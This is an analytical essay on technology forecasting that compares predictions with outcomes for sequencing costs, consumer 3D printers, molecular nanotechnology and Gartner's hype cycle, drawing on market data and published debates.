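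Developments outside the cost data pointed to the 2008 plunge in sequencing costs. NHGRI's *The Road to the $1000 Genome* (2010) dates NHGRI's first grants for much cheaper sequencing to 2004. Second-generation machines appeared in 2005. Illumina says an early model from Solexa, whose technology it acquired, could sequence a genome for around $1 million. NHGRI's cost series still showed $7.1 million in late 2007 because it did not reflect the switch to the new machines until the next report. Anyone following the machines would have expected a sharp fall, though probably not one of this size.

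The end of the plunge was harder to predict. The cost per genome fell 95% in the year to October 2008, 79% in the next and 59% in the one after that, which looks like a trend coming to an end. Then it fell 73% in the year to October 2011, and a forecaster might reasonably have concluded that the slowdown was over. The following year it fell only 15%. Rob Carlson, who tracked sequencing prices, wrote on the biotechnology site SynBioBeta that they had "stopped falling precipitously", but only after the flattening had appeared in the data. He made an exception for Illumina's new machines, whose performance was still unproven, and said that another exponential decline would depend on innovation, demand and competition.

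## Consumer 3D printing: fast improvement without the predicted home market

A 3D printer builds an object layer by layer from a digital design. In the early 2010s, many investors and journalists expected households to buy 3D printers as they had bought paper printers. Unlike fusion, 3D printing kept improving. By one measure, industrial 3D printers were advancing about as fast as computer chips. But few households wanted a 3D printer, and by 2016 the idea looked like a fad. Sales of cheap printers then rose sharply in the 2020s, which makes the forecasts harder to judge.

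### Boom and layoffs

Charles Hull invented stereolithography, the first widely used 3D printing process, in 1984. It hardens liquid resin with ultraviolet light, and for two decades companies used it and similar processes mainly to make prototypes. Before 2007, a 3D printer cost about $100,000, according to *CONTEXT Report*. Most home printers use a cheaper process called extrusion, in which a heated nozzle lays down melted plastic in thin lines. The manufacturer Stratasys held the main patent on extrusion until 2009.

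In the mid-2000s Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath in England, started RepRap, a project to design a printer that could make most of its own parts (*3D Printing*, 2014). Anyone could copy the designs. Three enthusiasts founded MakerBot in Brooklyn in 2009 and sold kits derived from RepRap, then finished machines. Stratasys bought the company in June 2013 for about $403 million in stock.

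That October the research firm Gartner announced that the 3D printer market had "reached its inflection point", meaning that sales were about to take off, not that growth would start to slow. It also expected that by 2016 there would be "a compelling consumer application", something people could make only at home on a 3D printer. Gartner's first shipment forecast was fairly modest, at 56,507 printers in 2013 and 75% growth in 2014 (Eddy, 2013, *3D Printer Market to Grow Rapidly Through 2015*).

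The later forecasts were much higher. Gartner (2014) expected shipments to more than double every year and pass 2.3 million in 2018. Gartner (2015) predicted 5.6 million for 2019, and Gartner (2016) predicted 6.7 million for 2020.

| Forecast made | For | Printers forecast | Later count or estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2014 | 2015 | 217,350 | 219,168 |
| October 2016 | 2016 | 455,772 | About 290,000 |
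| October 2014 | 2018 | 2.3 million | About 370,000 |
| October 2016 | 2020 | 6.7 million | About 2.9 million |

The last column combines several sources and is rough. The 2015 count is from Gartner. The 2016 estimate applies the 32% growth reported in IT-Online's *Desktop 3D printers lead sector growth* (2017) to that count. The 2018 figure, from PCR's *3D printer market rises again thanks to demand for industrial models* (2019), was a late estimate for personal printers, which made up nearly all shipments. The 2020 figure is an average for 2020 to 2023, calculated from market shares that the printer maker Creality later published.

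Gartner's forecast for 2015 was within 1%, but its forecast for 2018 was about six times too high. The actual figure for 2018 comes from the market research firm CONTEXT, which counted most kits only indirectly, according to 3D Printing Industry, and kits were then among the bestselling printers. Even if the true number was twice CONTEXT's figure, Gartner's forecast was still about three times too high. Its forecast for 2016 was also far too high, even though Gartner made it with less than three months of the year left.

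*Wohlers Report 2013 Reveals Continued Growth in 3D Printing and Additive Manufacturing* (Wohlers Associates, 2013) estimated that sales of printers under $5,000 grew 346% a year from 2008 to 2011, but only 46% in 2012. Most buyers were hobbyists, engineering students and schools. The slowdown was a warning, but it didn't prove that a slump was coming, since 46% growth is still fast and sales did speed up again for a while. Still, a forecaster who expected sales to double every year needed a reason to think that people outside these groups would start buying.

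The companies that had bet on the home market soon retreated. In April 2015 MakerBot laid off about a fifth of its staff and closed its three shops, and in October it laid off another fifth. 3D Systems, the company Hull had founded, announced in December that it would stop making its $999 home printer. Between January 2014 and early 2016, its shares lost more than 92% of their value, and Stratasys shares lost more than 86%.

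The share prices reflect more than the home market, because both companies earned most of their money from industrial customers. Industrial and professional shipments fell 10% in 2016, while desktop shipments rose 34%. Desktop shipments first fell year over year in early 2018, and CONTEXT blamed the fall partly on "the lack of a true consumer market".

### The machines were improving

Benson, Triulzi and Magee (2018), in *Is There a Moore's Law for 3D Printing?*, estimated that industrial stereolithography improved 37.6% a year. Their method combines what buyers want from a machine, such as speed and fine detail, into one performance score and divides it by a constraint such as price. They then fit an exponential curve to the scores of machines from different years. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) lists the same rate in a table of 28 technologies.

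In this group's work, the rate is usually the k in e^(kt), so stereolithography's 37.6% means that its performance doubles about every 1.8 years. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (Woo and Magee, 2017) gives 36.3% on the same scale for the number of transistors on a chip. By this measure, stereolithography improved about as fast as chips did under Moore's law.

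Metal printing has a similar record. In powder bed fusion, a laser or electron beam melts thin layers of metal powder. In *Empirical estimation of metal powder bed fusion technological improvement rate* (2024), Alves de Campos, Torres Ferreira and colleagues estimated an improvement rate of 26.8% a year, using specifications for as many commercial machines as they could find. An earlier estimate based on patents was 33.3%. The new figure is probably better, though they had to simplify their ideal performance score because some data were missing or unreliable.

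Neither study covers home printers, and industrial printers can double their output per dollar without home printers becoming any easier to use. The evidence on home printers is mostly about price and comes from the trade press. 3D Printing Industry wrote in 2018 that printers like the UP Plus 2 cost around $2,000 in 2013 and that an equivalent now cost $200, a fall of about 37% a year. Chen, in *Creatily makes 3D printers*, describes a slower decline, from $4,000 or more to as little as $199 over a decade, or about 26% a year.

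These comparisons are loose because many of the cheap printers were kits that buyers had to assemble, and some had poor customer support. The average price of a desktop printer fell 19% in 2016, from $1,302 to $1,052, but that average also changes when buyers switch to simpler models. Still, these differences are unlikely to fully explain a tenfold price drop. Home printers were getting cheaper quickly during the years when sales fell short of the forecasts.

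### Why households didn't buy

One problem was that print time grew with an object's volume. In DirectIndustry's example, a one-inch cube takes an hour to print. A two-inch cube has eight times the volume and takes eight hours, and a four-inch cube takes 64. Carl Bass, then head of the design software company Autodesk, warned that Moore's law didn't apply to 3D printing even though printers contain microprocessors. If all of stereolithography's improvement had gone into speed, cutting the four-inch cube's print time to an hour would have taken about 11 years.

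Long prints also have more time to go wrong. Plastic can come loose from the base or clog the nozzle, which often ruins the object. A printer with a 1% chance of failing in any given hour would finish a one-hour print 99% of the time, but a 64-hour print only about 53% of the time. In *Creality’s Hong Kong listing bid lays bare its retreat*, Cheng names low success rates, the difficulty of designing objects and the cost of materials as three things that held back adoption for years.

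Observers knew about most of these problems during the boom. Around the end of 2013, business professors Tim Laseter and Jeremy Hutchison-Krupat argued against home printing in *A Skeptic's Guide to 3D Printing*, published in strategy+business. They were responding to claims such as the investment adviser Motley Fool's prediction that 3D printing would close 112,000 Chinese factories.

The professors pointed out that a paper printer can print almost anything its owner wants, whereas a 3D printer may work with only one kind of plastic and requires much more skill. MakerBot charged $48 for a kilogram of plastic, or roughly 84 cents per cubic inch, far more than the cost of a finished plastic product from a typical factory. A household would always pay more for plastic than a factory that buys it by the tanker car. They doubted that people would soon print a plastic fork or a chess piece instead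 of buying one at Walmart.

Gartner's analysts were also skeptical about households. In August 2014, alongside one of its yearly "hype cycle" charts, Gartner (2014) put consumer 3D printing five to ten years from mainstream adoption. It said even a few hundred dollars was too much for most consumers, and that using a 3D printer was much harder than "hitting print" on a paper one. Yet two months later, it named consumer adoption of printers under $1,000 as a main reason to expect 2.3 million sales in 2018. In the same forecast, it expected only 10% of those cheap printers to be easy to set up by 2016.

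By September 2015, Gartner was saying that schools and universities, not households, were the main buyers of cheap printers, but it still raised its long-range forecast.

The skeptics were less accurate about cost. Laseter and Hutchison-Krupat used Wright's law to predict that the cost of 3D printers would fall like that of gas ranges, whose cumulative production had doubled only once in 20 years, rather than that of microchips. They reasoned that motors and casings were already mature products, and that production would be slow to double because few households would buy a printer.

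Cumulative sales of 3D printers doubled about five times in nine years. Manufacturers had sold around half a million by 2015, and they sold almost 16 million more from 2020 to 2024. The price fell much faster than the professors expected, but they were right that most households wouldn't buy a 3D printer in the near future.

### Faster improvement and faster adoption

Products that improve faster do tend to spread faster. Woo and Magee tested this on 18 products in the United States, from the car and the washing machine to the DVD player and the hospital MRI scanner. They measured adoption speed as the number of percentage points of potential buyers gained per year, at three stages: from market entry to 10%, from 10% to 30%, and from 30% to 50%. They matched each product with the improvement rate of its main technology, then fitted an equation of this form:

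ln(adoption speed) = constant + γ · k + adjustments for price and type of buyer

Here k is the improvement rate in percent, and γ measures how strongly it relates to adoption. At the earliest stage, γ is 0.0213, so a technology that improves ten percentage points faster tends to be adopted about 24% faster. The relationship weakens at each later stage and isn't statistically significant between 30% and 50%. Woo and Magee think it weakens because the market is filling up. They found no sign that the technologies improved more slowly as adoption went on.

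Stereolithography's 37.6% rate describes industrial machines, but it can be put into this equation as an illustration. A household product improving at that rate would reach 10% of homes in about five years if it cost under $1,000 on average, and in about 12 years if it cost more. Counting from MakerBot's start in 2009, that means between 2014 and 2021.

Home 3D printers fell far short of the predicted market. 3D Printing Industry's *Creality to go public in new IPO* reports an estimate that people owned 15.8 million consumer 3D printers worldwide in 2024. That number matches estimated shipments for 2020 to 2024, so it apparently leaves out older printers and includes any newer ones that were thrown away. Laseter and Hutchison-Krupat put the number of Western households at 480 million. Even if each printer had been in a different Western home, only 3.3% of those homes would have had one.

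The equation may have been too optimistic because of how Woo and Magee chose their products. All 18 eventually reached more than half of their potential buyers, so the sample leaves out failures, much like the one Wagenvoort and colleagues used. The sample is also effectively smaller than 18, because five household appliances share one improvement rate, for electric motors, and the personal computer, laptop and tablet share another.

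Fast improvement may even delay sales. Woo and Magee mention this possibility but couldn't test it with their data. Someone who wanted a 3D printer in 2013 could pay $2,000 or wait five years and pay $200, so a person with no urgent use for one had good reason to wait.

However, a product that hasn't reached 10% of homes after 15 or 20 years hasn't necessarily failed. In Woo and Magee's data, video recorders took about 19 years to reach 10% of American homes, and dishwashers took 50. A dishwasher at least did a job that every household already had, which made it easier to see why people might eventually want one.

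### The revival

Chinese companies now make more than 90% of entry-level printers, so the turnaround is clear in Chinese customs data. China exported about 535,000 3D printers in 2017 and 5.03 million in 2025, most of them desktop machines, according to *Asia AM Watch*. Growth averaged 32% a year but was uneven, with a boom in 2020 and 2021 and a drop in 2022. In the first half of 2026, exports rose another 90% to 3.62 million (Stevenson, 2026, *Chinese 3D Printer Exports Surge 90% in First Half of 2026*).

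Creality led the market for several years with cheap printers such as the Ender-3, introduced in 2018. Bambu Lab has since overtaken it. Bambu Lab sold 1.2 million printers in 2024, or 29% of the world total, which implies total sales of about 4.1 million. CONTEXT's *Quarterly Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Rebound Amid Continued Record-Breaking Entry-Level Growth* (2026) found that shipments of printers under $2,500 grew 26% in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, they were up 39% on a year earlier, and Bambu Lab, Creality, Elegoo and Anycubic made 88% of the printers shipped, according to CONTEXT's *Quarterly Global Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Surge* (2026).

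Low prices alone don't explain the revival, although Chinese manufacturers credit them. Creality's bestseller on a major shopping site costs 1,899 yuan, or about $275, according to the Cailian Press (财联社) report *国产消费级3D打印，拿下全球9成份额* (2026). But buyers could already get a usable printer for around $200 in 2018, when desktop shipments were falling. Many buyers have since chosen to pay more. Creality's average price rose from 1,306 yuan in 2022 to 2,404 in 2025, while the number of printers it sold fell from 842,000 to 742,000. The average value of an exported Chinese printer also rose by about 10% in the year to mid-2026.

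The amount of work the owner had to do changed more. Bambu Lab's X1, launched in 2022, brought fast, multicolor printing to consumers. Printers now commonly adjust themselves before printing and check for faults, so fewer prints fail. Creality advertises a top speed of 600 millimeters a second, while printers of the MakerBot era usually ran at 100 or less. Owners who can't design objects can choose from almost 3 million models on Bambu Lab's website, and AI tools can help them make new ones.

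These are mostly the obstacles that skeptics had listed a decade earlier. Materials are still a considerable expense, though. One manufacturer told Cailian Press that a year's materials for a printer cost about as much as the printer itself.

It is less clear how many of these printers are in homes, because CONTEXT counts sales to consumers, professionals and "print farms" together. Print farms are small factories that run many cheap printers at once, and CONTEXT says they account for a growing part of demand. According to the Cailian Press report, Chinese print farms have about 300,000 machines. That is far fewer than China exports in a year, but the count is incomplete and excludes farms in other countries. Print farms are close to the opposite of what people predicted in 2013, since their customers buy finished objects as they would from any other factory.

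The "compelling consumer application" that Gartner expected by 2016 has not appeared either. 3D Printing Industry's *Bambu Lab data highlights sustained 3D printing activity and creator growth* reports that the most-printed model on Bambu Lab's platform is still Benchy, a small boat that people use to test their printers. This is weak evidence, because every new owner has a reason to print a test boat, and few will want the same vase or replacement part. But if most households needed to print a particular object, it would probably have overtaken Benchy by now.

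Gartner's forecasts of how many printers the industry would sell were mostly wrong about the date. An industry analyst told Cailian Press that Chinese exports should reach about 8 million printers in 2026. If they do, sales will pass 6.7 million, the number Gartner predicted for 2020, about six years late. In 2018, CONTEXT analyst Chris Connery said that a true consumer market would sell millions of printers a year, and by that standard one now exists.

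Someone who concluded in 2018 that desktop printing was finished would also have been wrong. Even some enthusiasts underestimated sales over the next few years. A forecast in 3D Printing Industry, made after the 2017 sales figures came out, put 2020 sales at 1 million in its conservative case and 1.5 million in its optimistic one. Annual sales in the early 2020s averaged about twice the optimistic figure. The same article described 100 million sales in 2030 as realistic, but reaching that number would now require sales to grow almost 90% a year from 2026.

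The predicted market of a printer in every home has not developed so far. Much of the demand still comes from hobbyists, schools, professionals and small manufacturers, as it did in 2013, though there are now many more of them and the printers are easier for beginners to use. Investors who correctly expected millions of sales could still have lost most of their money by buying shares in 3D Systems or Stratasys, because Chinese companies made the printers. Creality's consultants expect people to own 40.4 million consumer printers by 2029. Even if each one were in a different Western home, more than nine in ten Western homes would not have one.

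## Molecular nanotechnology: a forecast without a measured trend

When people predicted a 3D printer in every home, printers were already on sale, but supporters of molecular nanotechnology predicted a far more capable factory that nobody had built in any form. The factory would use tiny machines to make products from individual molecules, bringing them together at chosen places, one chemical reaction at a time. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler published the idea in 1981, and by the 1990s he thought such a factory could arrive within 10 to 20 years, but none exists as of 2026.

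### From proteins to desktop factories

Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and let random motion bring them together. In *Molecular engineering*, Drexler (1981) proposed holding the molecules in position instead, so that they would react only where an engineer wanted. Ribosomes in living cells already do something like this when they build proteins by joining amino acids in the order that a gene specifies.

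Drexler expected engineers to begin by designing proteins that fold into parts. These parts would assemble into machines in water, much as the 50 or more proteins of a ribosome do in a test tube. The protein machines would then build a second generation of machines from stiffer, more strongly bonded materials. These new machines could work without water and at extreme temperatures.

In 1981 chemists couldn't predict how a natural protein would fold, which seemed to block the plan at the start. Drexler answered that engineers didn't need to understand every protein, only to find some that folded predictably. A chain of 1,000 amino acids, each one of 20 kinds, has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences. Even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, there would be 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from. This is a good argument that usable designs exist, but it doesn't show how long engineers would take to find one.

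Errors were another concern. A machine that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish a 10,000-step structure without a mistake only about once in 22,000 tries. Drexler proposed inspecting the work and correcting faults, as cells do when they copy DNA. The remaining error rate is roughly the original rate multiplied by the share of errors that the inspection misses. If that share is also one in 1,000, the error rate falls to one in a million, and 99% of the structures have no errors.

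Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) brought the idea to the public. Its machines, called assemblers, would bond atoms in "virtually any stable pattern" (quoted in Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*). *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes the book's assembler as a factory smaller than a cell, with conveyor belts inside and arms outside for building copies of itself. According to *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), Drexler expected assemblers to bring something close to immortality and open the solar system to settlement. Drexler also warned that self-replicating machines could threaten all life on Earth.

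Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) replaced these assemblers with desktop-sized factories. *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006) explained that tiny self-replicating machines had turned out to be needlessly complicated. Drexler expected a 10-kilogram factory to produce its own weight in goods within a few hours.

One common objection, which Reason's *It's a Small, Small World* reports, was that molecules never keep still, so nobody could build a machine out of them. Physicists can calculate how far a part will typically jitter:

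σ = √(k_B · T / s)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the part's position, k_B is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and s is the part's stiffness. At room temperature, a tool with a stiffness of 10 newtons per meter jitters by about 0.02 nanometers, an eighth of the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. A stiff enough tool could therefore target one atom without hitting its neighbor.

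Much of the case for molecular nanotechnology rests on calculations like this one. According to EFF's *Nanotech Engines of Hyperbole*, written seven years after *Engines of Creation*, even skeptical chemists admitted that the simulated gears and bearings would work if someone could push the particles into place. But even a correct calculation of how a finished machine would behave does not help a forecaster predict when someone will build it.

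### Dates without a rate

At a US Senate hearing in June 1992, Al Gore asked Drexler what to expect by 2010. Drexler replied that he could calculate how molecular machinery would behave but not how fast a research program would progress. He still gave a date, as he usually did when asked.

Other advocates also gave dates. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, later collected several of them and wondered whether the technology would always seem to be about 20 years away. The table adds forecasts from Freitas and Merkle and from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, including one from Kurzweil's *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003).

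| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Date implied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | Drexler | 15 years "would not be surprising" for large-scale applications | 2007 |
| 1994 | Drexler | Plan on 20 years if counting on the benefits, 10 if worried about rivals | 2004–2014 |
| 2003 | Kurzweil | Molecular assembly helps to fight poverty and disease | 2020s |
| 2004 | Freitas and Merkle | One to two decades to an assembler is plausible | 2014–2024 |
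| 2005 | Kurzweil | Most likely year for advanced nanotechnology to arrive | 2025 |
| 2013 | James Burke, science historian | Kits for home "nano-fabricators" | 2040 |

Most of these dates have passed, which makes this a hype episode, though some of the forecasts were cautious. Drexler's 1994 figures were planning assumptions. The computer scientist Hans Moravec, reviewing *Engines of Creation*, put Drexler's estimate at under 50 years, a period that ends in 2036. Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress* called the timetable unpredictable.

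When advocates did cite trends, they tended to take them from neighboring fields. Elon University's database of old predictions includes one from *Wired* in 1993 that miniaturization trends pointed to molecule-sized devices around 2015. In 2006 Drexler wrote that DNA technology and microelectronics had improved more than a billionfold, and that the work leading to molecular manufacturing would "share this dynamism". But the chip trend came from printing ever finer patterns on silicon, which doesn't show progress in positioning molecules.

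### Drexler and Smalley

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes. He had once admired Drexler and given copies of his books to Rice's governors. But in *Scientific American* in September 2001, he argued that putting every atom in its place would take "magic fingers" (quoted by the Foresight Institute). Drexler answered with an open letter in 2003, and *Chemical & Engineering News* published their exchange that December.

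Smalley originally argued that, to control a reaction, an assembler would need a separate finger for every atom near the reacting site. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would bond to a finger and stay attached. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, whose bonds already hold their atoms together, and enzymes and ribosomes control reactions without fingers.

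Smalley said that molecules would be harder to control than single atoms, because each molecule contains several atoms. He argued that if Drexler had enzymes in mind, the machine would have to work in water, where nobody can make steel or a silicon crystal. He also asked where the enzymes would come from and how the machine would detect its mistakes.

Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Computers and conveyors would deliver the molecules, and spare parts would take over from broken ones. Each molecule would meet only its intended partner, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. He predicted that the factories would perform millions of steps a second, as reliably as a computer's switches. He had conceded in 1981 that protein machines would need water, which is why he wanted a second generation made of other materials.

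Smalley made his best objection in his last letter. He agreed that pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but said it usually won't be the one you want. Several atoms have to move in the right way at once, and an enzyme makes this happen by surrounding and guiding the molecules. He doubted that a mechanical arm could carry out more than a very short list of reactions reliably. Drexler had already suggested that when a reaction fails, engineers can change the conditions or try to build something else. This approach works only if there are enough reliable reactions to build the machines he described, and neither man had the experimental results to show how many there were.

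Both men also overreached. Smalley took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as a sign that Drexler secretly agreed with him. Drexler pointed to the decade of scrutiny that *Nanosystems* had withstood, but nobody had been able to test its predicted speeds and error rates in a laboratory.

### The 2006 review

Congress asked for a study of molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) also considered Drexler's proposal. It found that self-assembly already worked for materials and simple devices. For more ambitious factories, it concluded that researchers could calculate speeds, error rates and energy efficiency in theory but not predict them with confidence.

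The committee had trouble judging feasibility because researchers had not demonstrated many of the key ideas. Computer models could show that a structure would be stable, but not how to make it. The committee placed the work in a tradition that includes Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space travel by rocket and recent studies of space elevators. A rocket put a satellite into orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's study, while nobody has built a space elevator, so a proposal in this tradition may or may not lead to a working technology.

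Drexler welcomed the committee's review as the informed judgment he had wanted for 20 years. The committee was kinder to him than Smalley had been, but it did not endorse his proposal. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations, which would also have given forecasters something to measure.

### A trillion dollars of what?

By then, "nanotechnology" usually no longer meant building with assemblers, the sense Drexler had popularized in the 1980s. Researchers who studied fine particles, thin coatings and small transistors had found that their work attracted more interest when they used the word too. The National Academies' *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002) defined nanotechnology as science and engineering on the nanometer scale. Drexler switched to "molecular manufacturing" and later to "atomically precise manufacturing", the term the grantmaker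 Open Philanthropy used when it investigated the subject.

The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, which began in 2001, mostly funded nanotechnology in this broader sense, including materials, chemistry and electronics. Drexler complained that its organizers spent "not one dime" on molecular manufacturing. An article in The New Atlantis argued that politicians thought they were investing in his version.

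In March 2001 the National Science Foundation, a US government funding agency, forecast that the nanotechnology market would reach $1 trillion a year by 2015, counting all products in which nanotechnology would play a key role. Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* objected that such definitions inflate the total. A $30,000 car with $10 worth of nanoparticles in its paint would add $30,000 to the total, rather than the $10 its nanomaterials are worth.

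The estimates below come from the National Research Council, Roco's *The long view of nanotechnology development* (2011), the National Science Foundation's *Market report on emerging nanotechnology now available* (2014) and eLCOSH Nano's *Nanotechnology* (2014).

| Year | What the estimate covers | Worldwide sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2004 | All nanotechnology, including long-established materials and processes | $158 billion |
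| 2004 | Emerging nanotechnology only | Under $13 billion |
| 2009 | Market that draws on new nanoscale knowledge | About $250 billion |
| 2013 | "Nano-enabled" products | Over $1 trillion |
| 2013 | Nanotechnology products, by a narrower count | $22.9 billion |

Anyone can call the forecast a success or a failure by choosing a definition after the fact. It came true two years early if nano-enabled products are counted, but under the narrower definition the market was still more than 40 times too small in 2013.

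The wider count has some justification. IEEE Spectrum's *Sales Figures for Nanomaterials Constitute Just One Economic Metric of Nanotechnology* argues that sales of materials alone can't capture the economic effect, and a cheap coating may add far more to a product's value than it costs. The best measure would be how much value the product would lose without the nanoscale part, but that is hard to estimate for thousands of products. Funk cites the forecast as an example of hype and notes that it helped to justify more than $20 billion in government support.

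Sales in the wider count grew 47% a year, from $339 billion in 2010 to $731 billion in 2012, according to Lab Manager's *Market report on emerging nanotechnology now available*. That looks like an exponential trend, but sales in this count can rise whenever a manufacturer adds a nanoscale ingredient to an existing product, and none of the money came from a factory of the kind Drexler described.

### What a trend line would have needed

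A forecaster would have needed a measure of the ability itself, such as how many molecules a machine can place in an hour, how often it makes a mistake, or how large a structure it can build.

In 1989 researchers at IBM spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, moving them with the needle of a scanning tunneling microscope. This took about 22 hours, a rate of 1.6 atoms an hour. Drexler had in mind a single arm that would make a million steps a second, or 3.6 billion an hour, which is about 31 doublings of the IBM rate. If the rate doubled every year, an arm would reach that speed in 2020. If it doubled every two years, the date would be 2051, and if it doubled every five years, 2144. The forecast depends almost entirely on the doubling time, and one experiment isn't enough to measure it.

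Even this comparison overstates the early work, because the xenon atoms were only weakly attached to a very cold surface and the researchers formed no strong chemical bonds. At a million atoms a second per arm, building a 10-kilogram carbon object in an hour would take more than 10¹⁷ arms.

Later research provides some numbers for related abilities, including one from DNA origami, in which short strands of DNA fold a long strand into a chosen shape. Masses are in daltons, and one dalton is roughly the mass of a hydrogen atom.

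| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sites arranged with a scanning probe | 35 (1989) | About 8,000 (2016) |
| Mass of a large DNA origami structure | About 5 million daltons (2006) | 1.2 billion daltons (2017) |
| Share of newly designed proteins that bind to their target in laboratory tests | Well under 1% (2022) | 19% (2023), 46% (2025) |

The first two rows imply doubling times of about 3.4 and 1.4 years, but two points are too few to extrapolate from, especially when they come from different laboratories with different aims. The 2016 result was a computer memory made by moving gaps in a layer of chlorine atoms, which again formed no strong bonds between building blocks. The DNA structure became so large because researchers joined many smaller pieces, and all of it assembled itself, with no arm placing the pieces.

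Protein design has the most impressive record. The three percentages come from different methods and targets, and a success rate can't keep doubling once it reaches 46%, but the improvement is real. A contest held every two years tests predictions of how natural proteins fold, the problem that chemists couldn't solve in 1981. The best median score on the hardest proteins was about 40 out of 100 in 2016, just under 60 in 2018 and 87 in 2020. Drexler was right that engineers would learn to design proteins, and that they could start before anyone could reliably predict how natural ones fold.

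Progress toward machines that place molecules is harder to plot. *Site-to-site peptide transport on a molecular platform using a small-molecule robotic arm* (2020) describes a molecular arm that moves a short chain of amino acids from one site to another. *Constructing covalent organic nanoarchitectures molecule by molecule via scanning probe manipulation* (2021) reports strongly bonded structures built on a surface with a probe, so Smalley's list of workable reactions isn't empty. Yet *A molecular assembler that produces polymers* (2020) describes using molecular machines to carry out chemical reactions as practically still at the proof-of-concept stage. These experiments demonstrate different abilities, so a forecaster can't plot them on a single trend line.

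Roco (2012), in *Nanotechnology Research Directions for Societal Needs in 2020*, reports that the workforce, papers, patents, sales and funding of nanotechnology as a whole grew by 16% to 33% a year between 2000 and 2010. Those figures measure how much work people were doing under the name of nanotechnology, and most of those people weren't trying to build an assembler.

The National Research Council's one extrapolation also came from chipmaking. If the smallest features in mass production kept halving every five years from 90 nanometers, manufacturers would be working at atomic scale in about 40 years, around 2046. The narrowest wires on the most advanced chips are now roughly 11 nanometers wide, so feature size has halved three times in 20 years instead of four. The committee warned that silicon transistors would stop working before they got that small, which could remove the reason to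 keep shrinking them.

### Impossible, untried or stalled

Defenders of molecular nanotechnology say that nobody has refuted the physics. The New Atlantis made this argument soon after the exchange with Smalley, and it is largely right. The "fat" and "sticky" fingers that Smalley criticized were not part of Drexler's design, and the objection about the short list of reactions raises a serious doubt but doesn't prove that the technology is impossible. Still, the lack of a refutation doesn't make molecular nanotechnology likely by any particular date, since physics permits many machines that nobody ever manages to build.

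The defenders are also right that no government paid for the coordinated engineering program Drexler wanted, but there were smaller attempts. MIT Technology Review reported that the start-up Zyvex intended to build his assembler. By 2022 its successor, Zyvex Labs, was selling a machine that draws patterns less than a nanometer wide by removing hydrogen atoms from silicon. In 2008 a British research council gave the physicist Philip Moriarty about £1.7 million to test whether a probe could build diamond structures atom by atom, but the project did not lead to a machine that does so.

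The full program is therefore better described as untried than as stalled, because it had no earlier rate of improvement to fall from. But the lack of funding is a weaker excuse than it seems. According to *Reason*, Drexler argued that the revolution could hardly be avoided, because several routes led to assemblers and each offered rewards along the way, even to researchers who didn't care about the final goal. Many of those rewards arrived, for example in protein design, but researchers used them to develop drugs and study cells, not to build assemblers.

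By 2003 Drexler was arguing that uncoordinated science projects could not achieve molecular manufacturing. In 2022, according to Contrary Research, he said researchers were still building tools to build the tools that would let them begin.

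## Whether attention, investment and patents predict progress

Molecular nanotechnology had popular books, a Senate hearing and well-known supporters, but no measured rate of improvement. Promoters often cite news coverage, investment or patents as proof that a technology is advancing, while skeptics may see them as signs of a bubble. Forecasters can observe these indicators years before a technology has a cost curve, so even a moderately reliable indicator would be valuable.

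### Gartner's hype cycle

Gartner, the firm that overestimated sales of 3D printers, has published charts of its "hype cycle" since 1995. Each chart places technologies along a single curve of expectations over time. A breakthrough or product launch gets people talking, and excitement rises to a "peak of inflated expectations." Interest falls into a "trough of disillusionment" when the products disappoint. Expectations then recover to a steady level as companies gradually work out what the technology is good for and adoption spreads.

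Gartner uses stock market activity, media coverage and questions from its clients to place a technology on the curve, according to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*. Gartner's Mark Raskino told the newspaper that a cycle can last from 10 to 30 years. That range makes the model almost impossible to refute, because a technology that has been out of favor for ten years may have failed or may still be on schedule.

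*Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010) examined 46 technologies on Gartner's energy charts from 2003 to 2009. For tidal power, solar cells and turning coal into gas before burning it, it also compared Gartner's placements with counts of news articles and web searches. It strongly criticized Gartner's approach and recommended basing it on a mathematical model. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's databases and found inconsistencies in its reports. Dedehayir and Steinert thought researchers could still study how expectations rise, fall and recover without adopting Gartner's cycle.

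The venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of Gartner's hype cycle charts in an essay that also appeared in Machine Learning Times as *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). His firm, Icon Ventures, said Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well." Of more than 200 technologies on the charts, over 50 appeared for only one year, and only a handful moved along the curve roughly as the model predicts. The blog post *Worth Reading* (2020) also reports his findings that many technologies died and that major ones became mainstream without anybody noticing.

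In 2024 *The Economist* estimated that only about a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole of Gartner's hype cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the "trough of disillusionment" never come out. By contrast, *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a 2020 study by Kaivo-Oja of 151 emerging technologies, most of which passed through all five stages.

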